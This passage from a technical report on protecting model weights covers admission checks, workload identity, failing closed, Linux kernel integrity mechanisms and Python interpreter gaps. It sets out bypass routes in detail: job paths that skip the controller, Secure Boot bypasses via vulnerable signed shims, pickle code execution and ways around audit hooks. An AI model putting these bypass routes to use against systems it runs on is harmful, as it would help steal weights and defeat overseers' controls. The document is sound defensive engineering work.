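*Deploy only what you trust* (Guo) describes the version of Google's check that the company sells for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its hosted Kubernetes service. Each stage of an organisation's build process signs the container image, and a policy lists the signatures an image needs, such as one from the build system and one from the testers. The check runs whenever Kubernetes creates or updates a Pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. It covers only the image, so the organisation needs another rule for the Pod's settings.

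The policy can also accept images by name pattern, which Guo recommends for outside software that never went through the organisation's build process. On a weight server this would be a mistake, because anyone able to upload to a matching location could run any code they liked on the server. Listing the exact hash of each outside image is safer, and GKE supports it.

The payments company Block wrote its own check as a plug-in for the admission controller it already ran. Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains that the plug-in uses the image's location to decide which key should have signed it, then verifies the signature. It also extracts signed build details, such as the repository and branch, for the policy to test. An image fails if its build details name the wrong build system, even if its signature is valid. Several open-source tools make similar checks. Kyverno, for example, refuses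 images that are unsigned or signed with the wrong key.

According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image satisfies a policy if at least one of the listed authorities validates it. If an administrator lists the build system and the security reviewers in one policy, a signature from either would be enough, though the administrator might expect the policy to require both.

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two stages of attestation. First, an agent on each server proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a private key held in a TPM. When a program on that machine later requests its certificate, the agent queries the kernel or Kubernetes about the program and compares the results with entries that administrators registered earlier. If they match, the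 program receives the certificate.

SPIRE checks different things from Google's system. The properties listed in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* include the user account that a program runs under, its Kubernetes namespace (a named division of the cluster) and its image, but not whether anyone reviewed the code. If an entry specified only a user account, any program that an intruder started under that account would receive the identity. Two commercial products are closer to Google's design. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes rules for checking an image's signatures before issuing an identity, and SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* describes a similar check that customers have to turn on.

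| System | What it checks | When | If the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Authorization for Borg | Reviewed source, trusted build and reviewed settings | Before the job receives its certificate, then at least daily | Can block the job, with the emergency flag as a backup |
| Binary Authorization on GKE | Required signatures on the image, or its place on a list | When Kubernetes creates or updates a Pod | Allows the job and logs the reason |
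| Block's plug-in | Signature by the expected key, and signed build details | When Kubernetes receives a request for a Pod | Refuses the job, except in system namespaces |
| SPIRE | The machine, and properties of the running program | When the program asks for its credential | The agent can still hand out certificates it has stored |

An organisation using Kubernetes would probably combine an admission check with SPIRE. Both need to check the image's hash. If the admission check approves image 4c81…e07a but SPIRE gives `inference-prod` to anything in the right namespace, an intruder who gets a different image past the admission check also gets the identity. Putting the approved hash in SPIRE's entry as well prevents this, but the organisation must then update the entry with each release.

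### Failing open and failing closed

Sooner or later the checking service will be unreachable when a job needs to start. A system that fails open then allows the job, and one that fails closed refuses it.

GKE fails open, meaning that it lets Pods start when the Binary Authorization check is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that Kubernetes creates Pods automatically all the time, for example to replace ones that have crashed. If GKE failed closed, these replacements could not start while the check was down. Traffic would move to the remaining Pods and could overload them until the whole service failed, even though nobody had deployed anything new. Failing open is a reasonable choice for most businesses.

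Failing open, which lets jobs start when the checking service is unreachable, is the wrong choice for weights. An intruder who can interrupt the connection to that service could then run any program, and the log would record the theft without preventing it. The disruption from failing closed depends on how many jobs need to restart. If 1 percent of the 400 inference jobs crash every hour and the checking service is down for two hours, about eight jobs, or 2 percent of capacity, would fail to restart. A power cut that stops all 400 jobs at once would be worse, because inference would stay down until the checking service returned.

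A compromise is to store recent approvals. During an outage, the controller could restart any job whose exact binary and settings passed the check in the past day, and refuse everything else. This addresses most of Google Cloud's objection, since crashed Pods usually restart with the same image. But a revoked binary may keep running for up to a day, so the security team needs a way to clear the stored approvals by hand.

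Block stores its results for an hour to make the check faster, because each request has a ten-second limit and a large release can create many Pods in a few seconds. The plug-in doesn't store errors that are probably temporary, such as a network timeout, so a brief fault won't cause an hour of refusals. Stored approvals can be out of date, so an image that passed just before the team revoked its key could still start for most of the next hour.

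Spradlin and colleagues give another example of a slow check causing trouble. Google's system originally looked up provenance in a database by the file's hash. Many different builds produce an empty file, so the empty file's hash had millions of records, and checking them all took far longer than the 100-millisecond target. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the provenance along with the binary.

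Failing closed can also prevent administrators from repairing the cluster. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5793* describes how an outside check that intercepts certain authentication requests can lock a cluster out of its own login system. This helps explain why Block's check fails open in the namespaces that hold Kubernetes' own components. On the example cluster, no job in those namespaces should be able to obtain an identity that can read the weights.

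### Jobs and commands that the check never sees

An admission check examines a job only when it starts. If an administrator later opens a command line inside an inference container, the commands run with that job's identity, but the policy doesn't apply to them. The organisation can leave command shells out of the image and forbid interactive sessions in the weight zone, but a flaw in the inference server might still let an intruder run code there.

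Some jobs also start without passing through the controller. Kubernetes publishes a list of these routes in its documentation:

| Route | What an intruder needs | What it gives them | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job files on a server | Write access to a folder from which the server starts its own jobs | A job that runs even if it fails the admission check | Turning the feature off, or restricting the folder |
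| The kubelet, the program on each server that starts containers | Access to its network interface | Commands inside any container on that server, with no entry in the audit log | Restricting the network port and the permissions |
| The cluster's database | A certificate that the database trusts | New jobs anywhere in the cluster | Protecting those certificates and limiting network access |
| The container software on a server | Access to its local connection point | New containers, and control of running ones | Limiting access to the root account |

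The kubelet's permissions are easy to get wrong. One of them looks read-only, and administrators may grant it to monitoring tools, but it also lets its holder run commands in containers.

An intruder with full control of a server needs none of these routes and can also copy a running job's certificate. Only enforcement on the server can stop him, but the identity system can still limit what he can reach from it. SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle* explains that a compromised SPIRE agent can obtain only the identities that administrators assigned to its server. If they assign `inference-prod` only to the 400 inference servers, an intruder on a storage server can't obtain it. This doesn't protect the inference servers, where the identity is available and the weights are already in memory.

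The controller needs the most protection. Anyone who takes over the SPIRE server can create any identity, so SPIFFE recommends putting it on separate hardware from the jobs it serves. Spradlin and colleagues advise configuring the servers to accept jobs only from the controller, since an intruder could otherwise bypass it. Administrators of the controller can also remove the policy. To address this, Kubernetes version 1.36 can load admission policies from files on the controller's own disk, which someone with only the cluster's normal management interface can't reach (Kubernetes, 2026). A cluster with several copies of the controller needs the same files on each one, because Kubernetes doesn't synchronise them.

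## Making the Linux kernel refuse unapproved files

An intruder with administrator rights on an inference server can start a program without submitting a job, which bypasses the admission check. On an ordinary Linux installation, the administrator account, called root, can also overwrite an approved program, load new code into the kernel or restart the machine with a different kernel. A rule on the server has to withstand all of these actions, so the software that enforces the rule needs protection too.

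Linux divides the work among several mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it checks | When | Which key | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The boot loader and, through it, the kernel | At power-on | Certificates stored in the machine's firmware | The firmware refuses to run the file |
| Module signing | Code that root adds to the running kernel | When the code loads | Keys built into the kernel | The kernel refuses the code, if the administrator has made signatures compulsory |
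| dm-verity | Each block of a read-only disk image | Whenever the kernel reads the block from disk | A key in the kernel's trusted keyring | The read fails |
| fs-verity | Each block of a single file | Whenever the kernel reads the block from disk | A key in a keyring of its own | The read fails |
| IMA appraisal | The contents of a whole file | Before the file runs | A key in the kernel's IMA keyring | "Permission denied" |
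| EVM | A file's metadata, such as its owner and IMA signature | When IMA appraises the file | A secret key on the machine, or a signing key | IMA refuses the file |
| IPE | Whether a file comes from a verified source | When a program starts or loads a library | A trusted key signs the policy | The kernel refuses the file and logs the rule |

### Starting only an approved kernel

Secure Boot begins in the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. The firmware keeps a list called db of the certificates and hashes it accepts, and a list called dbx of those it forbids. It runs a boot program only if the program matches an entry in db and none in dbx.

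Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates in db. As the security firm ESET explains, Linux distributions therefore use a shim, a small boot program that Microsoft signs once and that contains the distribution's own certificate. The shim uses this certificate to check GRUB 2, the usual Linux boot loader, and GRUB 2 uses it to check the kernel.

This chain can leave the boot settings unprotected. Some of the later mechanisms have a log-only mode that an administrator can select with a boot setting, so an intruder could change the setting and restart the server. Microsoft protects the settings in its container systems with a unified kernel image, a single signed file that holds the kernel, the first files it needs and its settings. If someone edits the settings, the signature check fails and the firmware won't load the file.

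Root can normally load modules, such as the GPU driver, into a running kernel. A module runs with the kernel's full privileges and could disable every other check, so the kernel should accept only signed modules. The organisation's own signature on the approved NVIDIA driver also meets this requirement, provided the kernel trusts the signing key.

Lockdown, added to Linux in 2019, blocks other routes into the kernel. Its integrity mode prevents root from bypassing the firmware to switch to an unsigned kernel, and from writing to kernel memory. Its confidentiality mode also prevents root from reading kernel memory. Neither mode stops root from using a debugger to read the inference program's memory, which holds the weights. Administrators should leave debuggers off the server, and they can set Yama, another kernel security module, to block this access until the next restart.

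### Checking a 4 GiB image one block at a time

Dm-verity protects a whole disk image, such as the one holding the operating system. The build system divides the image into blocks and combines their hashes into one root hash, much as a transparency log does with its entries. For a 4 GiB image with 4 KiB blocks and SHA-256, the arithmetic is:

1. The image has 4 GiB ÷ 4 KiB = 1,048,576 data blocks.
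2. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a 4 KiB block holds 128 hashes. The hashes of all the data blocks fill 8,192 blocks.
3. The hashes of those 8,192 blocks fill 64 blocks.
4. The hashes of those 64 blocks fit in one block, and the hash of that block is the root hash.

The tree therefore has three levels of hash blocks below the root hash. Its 8,257 blocks take up about 32 MiB, which adds 0.8 percent to the size of the image.

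When a server has just started and reads one data block, the kernel hashes that block and compares the result with the entry in the lowest level of the tree. It then hashes the lowest-level, middle and top blocks in turn, checking the first two against the level above and the top block against the root hash. This first read takes four hashes and fetches 16 KiB from the disk instead of 4 KiB. The kernel keeps the verified hash blocks in memory, so reading a neighbouring data block takes only one more hash.

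If the root hash is inside the signed boot image, an intruder can't alter it. The organisation can also sign the hash separately. The kernel then checks the signature when it sets up the disk, normally against its built-in trusted keys. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a read fails if any hash between the data and the root doesn't match, and an administrator can also set the machine to restart when this happens.

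Some options weaken the protection, including one that makes the kernel verify each block only the first time it reads it. This option suits small devices with slow processors, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, it does not detect tampering while the machine is running. GPU servers have enough processing power to do without it.

### Signing each file

Dm-verity works only on read-only disks, but the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check files on a writable disk. IMA can record what ran, which only detects changes, or it can appraise files by comparing their contents with a stored hash or signature before allowing them to run. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the hash or signature is usually kept in an extended attribute, a small field that the file system stores alongside the file.

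A stored hash alone gives little protection against an intruder with root access. According to the Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture*, IMA in its enforcing mode creates hashes for new files and updates them when files change. If the intruder writes a program to disk that copies the weights, IMA can give it a matching hash. The rule must therefore require a signature, which the intruder can't make. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 ships with a sample policy that has such a rule for programs.

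The built-in IMA policies are too narrow for a weight server. The `appraise_tcb` policy covers only files that root owns and skips tmpfs, a file system held in memory. An intruder could start a program from tmpfs or from a non-root user's account, so the organisation needs a rule that covers every program wherever it is stored.

The Extended Verification Module (EVM) computes a keyed hash or a signature over a file's metadata, including its owner and security label, so IMA can refuse the file if the metadata changes. Without EVM, an intruder who can alter the disk could change a program's owner or label, which might give the program more access, while leaving its contents and signature alone.

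Fs-verity applies dm-verity's method to individual files. Once it is enabled on a file, the contents become read-only and the kernel checks each block against a hash tree as it reads. Fs-verity doesn't require files to have this protection, so an intruder can still run an unprotected file unless another mechanism blocks it.

### Allowing files by their origin

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) provides that missing rule. Microsoft developed it for its own cloud servers, and it became part of the standard kernel in Linux 6.12, released in November 2024. IPE checks whether a file comes from an approved dm-verity image, has an approved fs-verity hash or signature, or is one of the files the kernel loaded at boot. It doesn't inspect the program's contents itself.

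A training exercise in Microsoft's *Azure Linux with OS Guard on AKS* illustrates the difference. The user runs a small program from the protected system folder, and IPE logs nothing. The user then copies the program to an unprotected folder and runs it there, and IPE logs a violation because the copy, though identical, is on an unverified disk.

For the inference servers in the example cluster, the policy could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

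```
policy_name=inference_servers policy_version=1.4.0
DEFAULT action=DENY

# Operating system image
op=EXECUTE  dmverity_roothash=sha256:7be0…41d9 action=ALLOW
op=KMODULE  dmverity_roothash=sha256:7be0…41d9 action=ALLOW
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_roothash=sha256:7be0…41d9 action=ALLOW

# Container image with the inference server
op=EXECUTE  dmverity_roothash=sha256:c35a…08f2 action=ALLOW
```

IPE checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. By default, it blocks anything that matches no rule, including an attempt to switch to another kernel. A single policy governs the host and all its containers, as SCALE's *Towards improving code integrity on Linux* explains, so an intruder can't escape it by working inside a container. The policy could instead accept any signed image, including old ones.

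The policy needs protection from root as well. The kernel accepts a new policy only if it carries a signature that leads back to one of the kernel's trusted keys, and it won't activate a version older than the current one. However, Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes two openings that matter here:

- Someone with the right privilege can switch a running machine from enforcing to log-only mode. Root normally has this privilege. The organisation can use SELinux, the access-control system on many Linux servers, to withhold it, and must also stop root from turning SELinux off.
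- The kernel forgets the minimum policy version when it restarts. An intruder who has kept an old signed policy could load it before the current one, so the signed boot image should load the current policy before anything else starts.

### Choosing an immutable image for the example cluster

The example cluster could use an immutable operating system image with dm-verity and IPE, or an ordinary mutable system with IMA.

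| | Immutable image with dm-verity and IPE | Mutable system with IMA |
|---|---|---|
| Routine updates | Build a new image, approve its root hash and restart | Replace signed files; restart for a new kernel |
| Cost of checking | Hashes only the blocks that a program uses | Hashes the whole file before its first use |
| Likely false refusals | Tools added after boot, and programs that generate machine code | Unsigned files, and files that have lost their signatures |
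| Old software with a known flaw | Removing one root hash retires the whole image | Old files still carry valid signatures |
| A disk or storage server under an attacker's control | The kernel checks each block as it arrives | The disk can supply a good file for the check and a bad one afterwards |

The immutable image takes more work to update. Microsoft replaces the whole image of its Azure Container Linux every week. If the example cluster did the same and restarted 20 of its 500 servers at a time, allowing 20 minutes for each group to start and reload the weights, a full update would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. During the update, 4 percent of the servers would be out of service. The inference server can have its own dm-verity image, so engineers can update it without replacing the operating system, but they still have to approve a new root hash each time.

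Performance probably won't decide the choice between dm-verity and IMA. The Linux kernel documentation gives on-demand checking as a reason to prefer dm-verity, but it gives no timings. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, IMA would take a second to check a 1 GB library before its first use, while dm-verity would take about a tenth of a second if the program used only 100 MB of it. Both times are negligible next to the 15 minutes allowed for loading the weights.

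IMA could still cause a long delay if its rules covered the weights. With `appraise_tcb`, IMA would hash the whole of a root-owned 1-terabyte weight file when the inference server first opened it, which would take about 17 minutes at that speed. The organisation should measure both designs on its own hardware, with the weights outside any rule meant for programs.

A kernel that refuses unapproved files can also refuse legitimate ones. Most Linux packages are signed, but the files inside them usually aren't, according to the Linux kernel documentation. An organisation using the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) may therefore have to sign thousands of files. Many copying tools also drop the extended attributes that hold these signatures unless they are set to keep them. Kernel updates can cause false refusals too. According to the Linux kernel change log, a new way of unpacking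 compressed modules stopped some modules from loading under IMA's Secure Boot policy, and developers had to widen the rule to accept another form of signature.

The main difficulty with IPE is machine code that a program generates as it runs. This code has no file behind it, so every IPE property that could approve it is false, and a policy that denies by default refuses it. An administrator can't make an exception for it without also admitting files from unverified disks. PyTorch includes oneDNN, a library that generates such code for the CPU. An inference server that does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs may not need oneDNN, but engineers have to test this before they commit to IPE.

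An immutable image with dm-verity and IPE is the better choice for the 400 inference servers and 60 fine-tuning servers if their software passes this test. IPE's developers designed it for machines like these, which have a fixed purpose and one owner who builds everything on them. The 40 interpretability servers can use the same operating system image, but researchers change their own programs too often to include them in the image. If a server has to run generated code, IMA with compulsory signatures is a reasonable second choice.

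The organisation will have to assemble much of this itself. In *Azure Linux with OS Guard*, Weston and Huruli (2025) announced a Microsoft system that combines dm-verity, IPE and SELinux, and offered an early version in which IPE enforced its policy. When Microsoft previewed the system on its hosted Kubernetes service, IPE only logged violations. As of June 2026, the successor that Microsoft recommends for production supported NVIDIA GPUs and dm-verity but not yet IPE.

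### Moving from logging to refusing

Both IMA and IPE can log violations without blocking them. This is the safest way to find out what a policy would break, but it offers no protection. In Microsoft's exercise, the copied program ran normally because IPE was only logging.

On the example cluster, the change could take five steps:

1. Load the policy in log-only mode on a few servers of each type. If the policy has a serious mistake, a restart removes it.
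2. Send the logs to another machine, because an intruder with root could delete them locally. Run long enough to include a release, a crash, a restart and any monthly maintenance.
3. Group the entries by file and rule, and find the cause of each group. Add legitimate programs to the image and remove whatever tries to start the others.
4. Enforce the policy on five inference servers, then 20, then all 400, keeping the previous image ready.
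5. Fix the enforcing mode in the signed boot settings, remove root's privilege to change it and raise an alarm if the mode changes.

Grouping matters because a few causes usually produce most of the entries. If a monitoring tool on each of the 500 servers starts one unapproved helper program every minute, it generates 720,000 entries a day, and one change to the image stops them all. IPE's option for logging permitted files records every program that starts, so administrators should leave it off except when testing a policy.

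Each IPE log entry includes the file and the rule that blocked it, so the cause is easy to find. Other error messages can be misleading. When the user in Microsoft's exercise tries to install a text editor on the read-only system disk, the installer reports that it needs 5 MB more space. Staff who don't know that a read-only disk can cause this error might spend hours looking for a full disk.

The admission policy's emergency rule needs a counterpart in the kernel, or the servers will refuse the urgent fix that two people have just approved. IPE can change policies without a restart, so the security team can sign a new version that adds the fix's root hash, load it on the 20 affected servers, and replace it two hours later with a higher version that omits the hash. The controller still has to stop copies of the fix that are already running. The next boot image must also carry a policy with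 a higher version than the emergency policy, or an intruder could reload the emergency policy after a restart.

### Vulnerable boot programs that machines still trust

A boot program with a valid signature can still have a serious flaw. BootHole, a GRUB 2 flaw disclosed in 2020, let an attacker run unsigned code before the operating system started. Blocking the vulnerable versions took three certificates and 150 hashes in dbx, about a third of the 32 kilobytes typically available for that list. Shim's developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which gives each boot component a security version number. A shim that supports SBAT refuses any component below a minimum version, so one number can replace a long list of hashes.

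Revocation can lag years behind a fix. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Windows boot loader in January 2022, but machines still accepted the older signed copies. BlackLotus, malware that installs itself in the boot process, carried one of those copies and used it to get past Secure Boot on updated machines. In July 2026, ESET said that Microsoft would soon add the 2011 certificate that makes machines trust those loaders to dbx, Secure Boot's revocation list.

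ESET also found 11 shims, all version 0.9 or earlier, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. An attacker who controlled a machine could install one of these shims and a vulnerable boot loader that the shim accepted, whatever operating system the machine normally ran. The shims predate SBAT, so they ignore its version limits. They also have a bug that lets an altered boot loader avoid a check for revoked certificates. The shim project had fixed this bug about ten years earlier.

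ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft blocked them on June 9. The Microsoft certificate that signed them expired later that month, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so servers without the June update still accept them. Nobody has a full list of the shims that Microsoft signed before 2017, when the review process became public. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (June 2026) warns of similar flaws in other signed boot software.

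HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, called the shim findings "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*. The example cluster can avoid much of this problem by trusting only its owner's keys at boot as well. To do this, administrators remove Microsoft's certificates from db and install the organisation's key. Network and graphics cards sometimes carry start-up code that relies on a Microsoft signature, so administrators may have to list that code by hash.

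The organisation then has to revoke only its own old boot images, a much shorter list. If it rents virtual machines, it may depend on the provider's firmware for this. In a CERT/CC advisory about a vulnerable signed firmware tool, Sarvepalli advises cloud providers to confirm that the updated dbx is in force, particularly on virtual machines.

Bypassing Secure Boot doesn't immediately expose the weights, because restarting a server clears them from memory and the key server checks the boot measurements before it releases the key again.

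### Kernel flaws and code that has no file

An intruder who takes over the kernel can turn off every check described here, because they all run in the kernel or depend on it. IPE's threat model excludes attacks on the kernel. Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw disclosed in 2022, let an ordinary user change the copy of a file that the kernel held in memory, even when the file was on a read-only disk. Dm-verity would not have detected the change, because it checks data as it comes off the disk and doesn't check the copy in memory again.

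Prompt updates are the main defence against kernel flaws, and on an immutable system each one requires a new image and a restart. Removing unused modules and system functions also helps, because it leaves an intruder fewer places to look for a flaw. A kernel flaw weakens the separation between containers, so servers that hold the weights shouldn't run unrelated jobs.

An intruder may also exploit a flaw in the inference server, which already has the weights in its memory, instead of starting a new program. IMA checks only files, so it misses code injected directly into the server's memory. IPE blocks such code if the policy denies by default, but it doesn't stop the intruder from chaining together pieces of the server's approved code.

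An attacker with root can also misuse approved tools. If the image includes a program for copying files over the network, he can use it to send out any weights readable on the disk, and neither IMA nor IPE will stop him. The approved image should therefore be small. Microsoft's OS Guard image has about 297 packages and no text editor, and an inference server may need fewer. An approved interpreter such as Python is much harder to remove, because the inference software often depends on it.

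## Closing the gap left by Python, notebooks and other interpreters

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions as text and carries them out. Python matters most here because developers write most machine-learning software in it. When someone runs a Python script on a server, the kernel lets Python start because the organisation has approved it. Python then opens the script, which the kernel treats like any other data file. An intruder can therefore run a 20-line script that copies the weights, although the kernel would block the same program if it were an unsigned binary.

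The example cluster uses Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a kernel mechanism, to allow files by origin. IPE could originally enforce its policy on an interpreter but had no visibility into the scripts the interpreter ran, as Huang (2025) explained in *ipe*, a proposed set of kernel changes.

### What the kernel sees when Python receives code

| How the code arrives | What the kernel sees | Can a file check catch it? |
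|---|---|---|
| A script that someone starts by its own name, as `./copy.py` | A request to execute the script | Yes |
| A script that someone passes to Python, as `python copy.py` | Python starting, then reading a file | Only if Python requests a check |
| An inline command, as `python -c "…"` | Python starting with some text as an argument | No, because there is no file |
| Standard input, the stream of data that a program receives when it starts | Python starting, then reading a stream | Only if the stream comes from a file and Python requests a check |
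| A notebook cell | Text arriving over a connection to a Python process that is already running | No, because there is no file |

A rule that only covers scripts executed directly, as in `./script.py`, is easy to avoid by running `python script.py` instead. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can also check file signatures when programs read the files, but a rule broad enough to catch every script would also cover logs and the weight file.

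Notebooks are the hardest case. A notebook is a document, usually open in a web browser, that mixes text with cells of code. When a researcher runs a cell, the browser sends its text to a Python process that may have started hours earlier. The kernel approved that process once and doesn't check the code sent to it. Signing the notebook file doesn't help, because a researcher can edit a cell and run it without saving. The 400 inference servers don't need notebooks, so the organisation should leave the software off them. The 40 interpretability servers need another way to contain new code, and that depends on how the organisation arranges its research.

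### Other programs that run code from data

Removing Python would still leave other interpreters on a typical GPU server:

| Interpreter | Where it appears | How to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Shells, such as Bash | Start-up scripts and health checks | Use a small compiled start-up program and leave the shell out |
| Just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code as a program runs | PyTorch and its CPU libraries | Generate the code during the build, or turn the feature off |
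| eBPF, a way to load small programs into the kernel | Monitoring and network tools | Withhold the privilege to load them, or approve a short list |
| Plug-ins, which a program finds and loads by name | Inference servers and monitoring agents | Fix the list in the signed image |
| Configuration and template languages | Settings files, and files stored beside a model | Use restricted loaders, and review the files as code |
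| Pickle, a Python format for saved objects | Model files and training checkpoints | Use a format that holds only numbers and text |

Some eBPF programs can read other programs' memory, so a monitoring agent with permission to load them should be counted as able to read the weights. The kernel checks that an eBPF program won't crash it, but a program that passes this check can still be harmful.

Many models come with a chat template, a short and easily overlooked piece of code that arranges a conversation into a single prompt. Until a fix in 2024, llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, processed these templates without sandboxing them, so a template inside a model file could run commands on the machine that loaded it.

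### Model files that run code, and what safetensors changes

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with given values. Whoever writes the file can choose the function, so loading an untrusted pickle amounts to running its author's program. PyTorch's usual method of saving a model uses pickle, and for years many people exchanged models this way.

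Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function by default rebuilds only tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) and a short list of other types. This reduces the risk that a malicious file will run code when loaded, but still relies on correct filtering. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that such a file could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on.

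The safetensors format, developed by the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions altogether. A file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions.
3. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

A weight file's header might describe a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. The loader calculates its size as 33,554,432 bytes and rejects the file if the start and end positions don't match that size. The format has no way to name a function, so an attacker would need a flaw in the loader to run code.

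Safetensors covers only the tensors. A model's folder may also hold a chat template and Python code for an unusual architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code if the caller turns on `trust_remote_code`, so the admission policy should forbid that option. Fine-tuning checkpoints also contain more than weights, and they often still use pickle for the rest. Converting an old pickle file requires opening it once, on a machine that will then hold the weights. That machine belongs in the weight zone and should have no network connection during the conversion.

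### Removing interpreters and accepting only data

An organisation can leave shells and unused interpreters out of its images. This takes little work, and an intruder can't add them back because the kernel blocks unapproved binaries. But a single remaining interpreter lets an intruder run unapproved scripts, and Python is hard to remove. Anthropic's loader design, described earlier, is more thorough because a script that runs outside the loader can't read the decrypted weights directly.

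Where Python has to stay, the organisation can fix its entry point so that the image starts one named module, ignores other arguments, and accepts only prompts and a few numbers, such as the maximum answer length. This prevents anyone from running code passed as an inline command or through standard input, provided the image has no ordinary `python` command.

A fixed entry point fails if the server treats some of its data as code. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, an open-source inference server, fixed a flaw in an optional component that loaded pickles from unprotected network connections. Anyone who could reach those connections could run code in the server, even if its operators had started only approved software.

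The organisation can also sign the whole set of Python modules as one bundle, most simply by putting them in the inference server's dm-verity image. This detects changes to the modules, but Python will still load a script from any other folder unless something makes it check the script first.

### Python's audit hooks

Python has had a place to add such a check since version 3.8. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design proposal that Python's developers adopted, describes two kinds of hooks, functions that Python calls at set points.

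The open hook runs whenever Python opens a file to execute it, including imported modules. It can verify the file and raise an error to stop it from loading. The audit hook runs when Python performs sensitive operations, such as compiling text into code, importing a module, opening a network connection or looking up a function named in a pickle. It receives the event's name and details, and can log the event, block the operation or end the process. Python's normal functions cannot remove an audit hook. With no hooks attached, Dower measured speeds from 1.05 times faster to 1.05 times slower across most benchmarks. The slowdown from a real policy depends on what its hooks do.

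The open hook misses code that doesn't come from a file. A program can read text by any means and pass it to Python's `exec` function, which runs it without calling the open hook. An audit hook receives an event for this, but it has to allow or block the code based on its text. Python's standard library also uses `exec`, so blocking it outright breaks normal programs.

Dower didn't intend the hooks to confine malicious code, and wrote that every past attempt to build a sandbox inside Python had failed. For instance, removing the ability to compile text also stops Python from importing modules. In a change titled *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, Python's developers later added a warning to the manual that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. At a minimum, security hooks must be added in C before Python starts, and modules that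 can change arbitrary memory, such as `ctypes`, must be removed.

The example cluster cannot meet that minimum, because PyTorch imports `ctypes` when it starts. People have also misunderstood the hooks' purpose. A Python developer posting as vstinner (2021) reported that a hacking competition had used the hooks as a sandbox, and that Python's security team then received reports of multiple issues.

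Audit hooks are still useful as an alarm if their log goes to another machine. An intruder who has just found a way to run Python code in the inference server may trigger an event before he can disable the hook.

### Linux's execution check for interpreters

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, lets an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a script to run as a program. The interpreter opens the script and calls the kernel with the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag. The kernel applies its execution rules without running the script and returns success or an error. The same rules then apply whether someone runs the script by name or passes it to Python.

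Two settings on each process tell interpreters how to use the result, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024):

| Setting | Script files | Inline commands and standard input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Run, whatever the result | Run |
| `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` | Run only if they pass | Run |
| `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` | Run, whatever the result | Inline commands don't run; standard input runs only if it comes from a file that passes |
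| Both | Run only if they pass | As in the row above |

Both settings together suit an inference server. An administrator can also lock them, so that a process can't turn them off later.

The kernel can't make an interpreter use the check. A comment in the kernel's *ima* patch describes enforcement as "left up to the discretion of the script interpreter". Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference list Python, Perl, Bash and the standard C library as software that must change.

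Standard Python has not made that change, so setting the two switches on a server that runs it achieves nothing. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's forum, a user proposed adding the check and could find similar work only for Perl. Another participant replied that support in the official version was not an option, partly because it would imply a promise of security that the project doesn't have the staff to keep, and suggested using audit hooks in a custom build instead.

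IPE gained support for the check in Linux 6.19 (Wu, 2025, *IPE update for 6.19*). On versions 6.14 to 6.18, the check runs without IPE, so a script in a temporary folder could pass if its permissions marked it as executable.

Someone could also change a script between the check and the moment Python reads it. The kernel blocks such changes while a script is being executed directly, and a 2025 proposal, *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, would let interpreters request the same protection. Storing scripts on a read-only image largely avoids the problem.

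### How PowerShell restricts itself on Windows

Windows has a working version of this arrangement for PowerShell, its main scripting language. Before running a script, PowerShell queries App Control, the Windows allowlisting system. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, a script that the policy allows runs with nearly all features. Since version 7.3, PowerShell either blocks other scripts or runs them in Constrained Language Mode. Commands typed by hand also run in this mode. The mode prevents code from loading arbitrary compiled code or calling methods on unapproved object types.

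PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode lets administrators type simple commands on a locked-down machine without letting them run arbitrary code. Python has no equivalent. PowerShell can offer this mode because its developers built the restrictions into the language.

Windows has the same weakness as Linux with other interpreters. *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, an older Microsoft guide to the same system, explains that the program running the script does all the enforcing. Allowing an interpreter that doesn't check the policy, such as many versions of Python, therefore allows every script it runs. The log can also mislead, because Windows may record a script as blocked when PowerShell ran it with restrictions.

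Updates can silently break this arrangement. The software company Patch My PC found that PowerShell scripts ran without restrictions on Windows 11 24H2 under AppLocker, an older allowlisting system, while the same policy still worked on the previous version of Windows. Administrators should repeat their tests after each upgrade.

### Converting the example cluster's inference server

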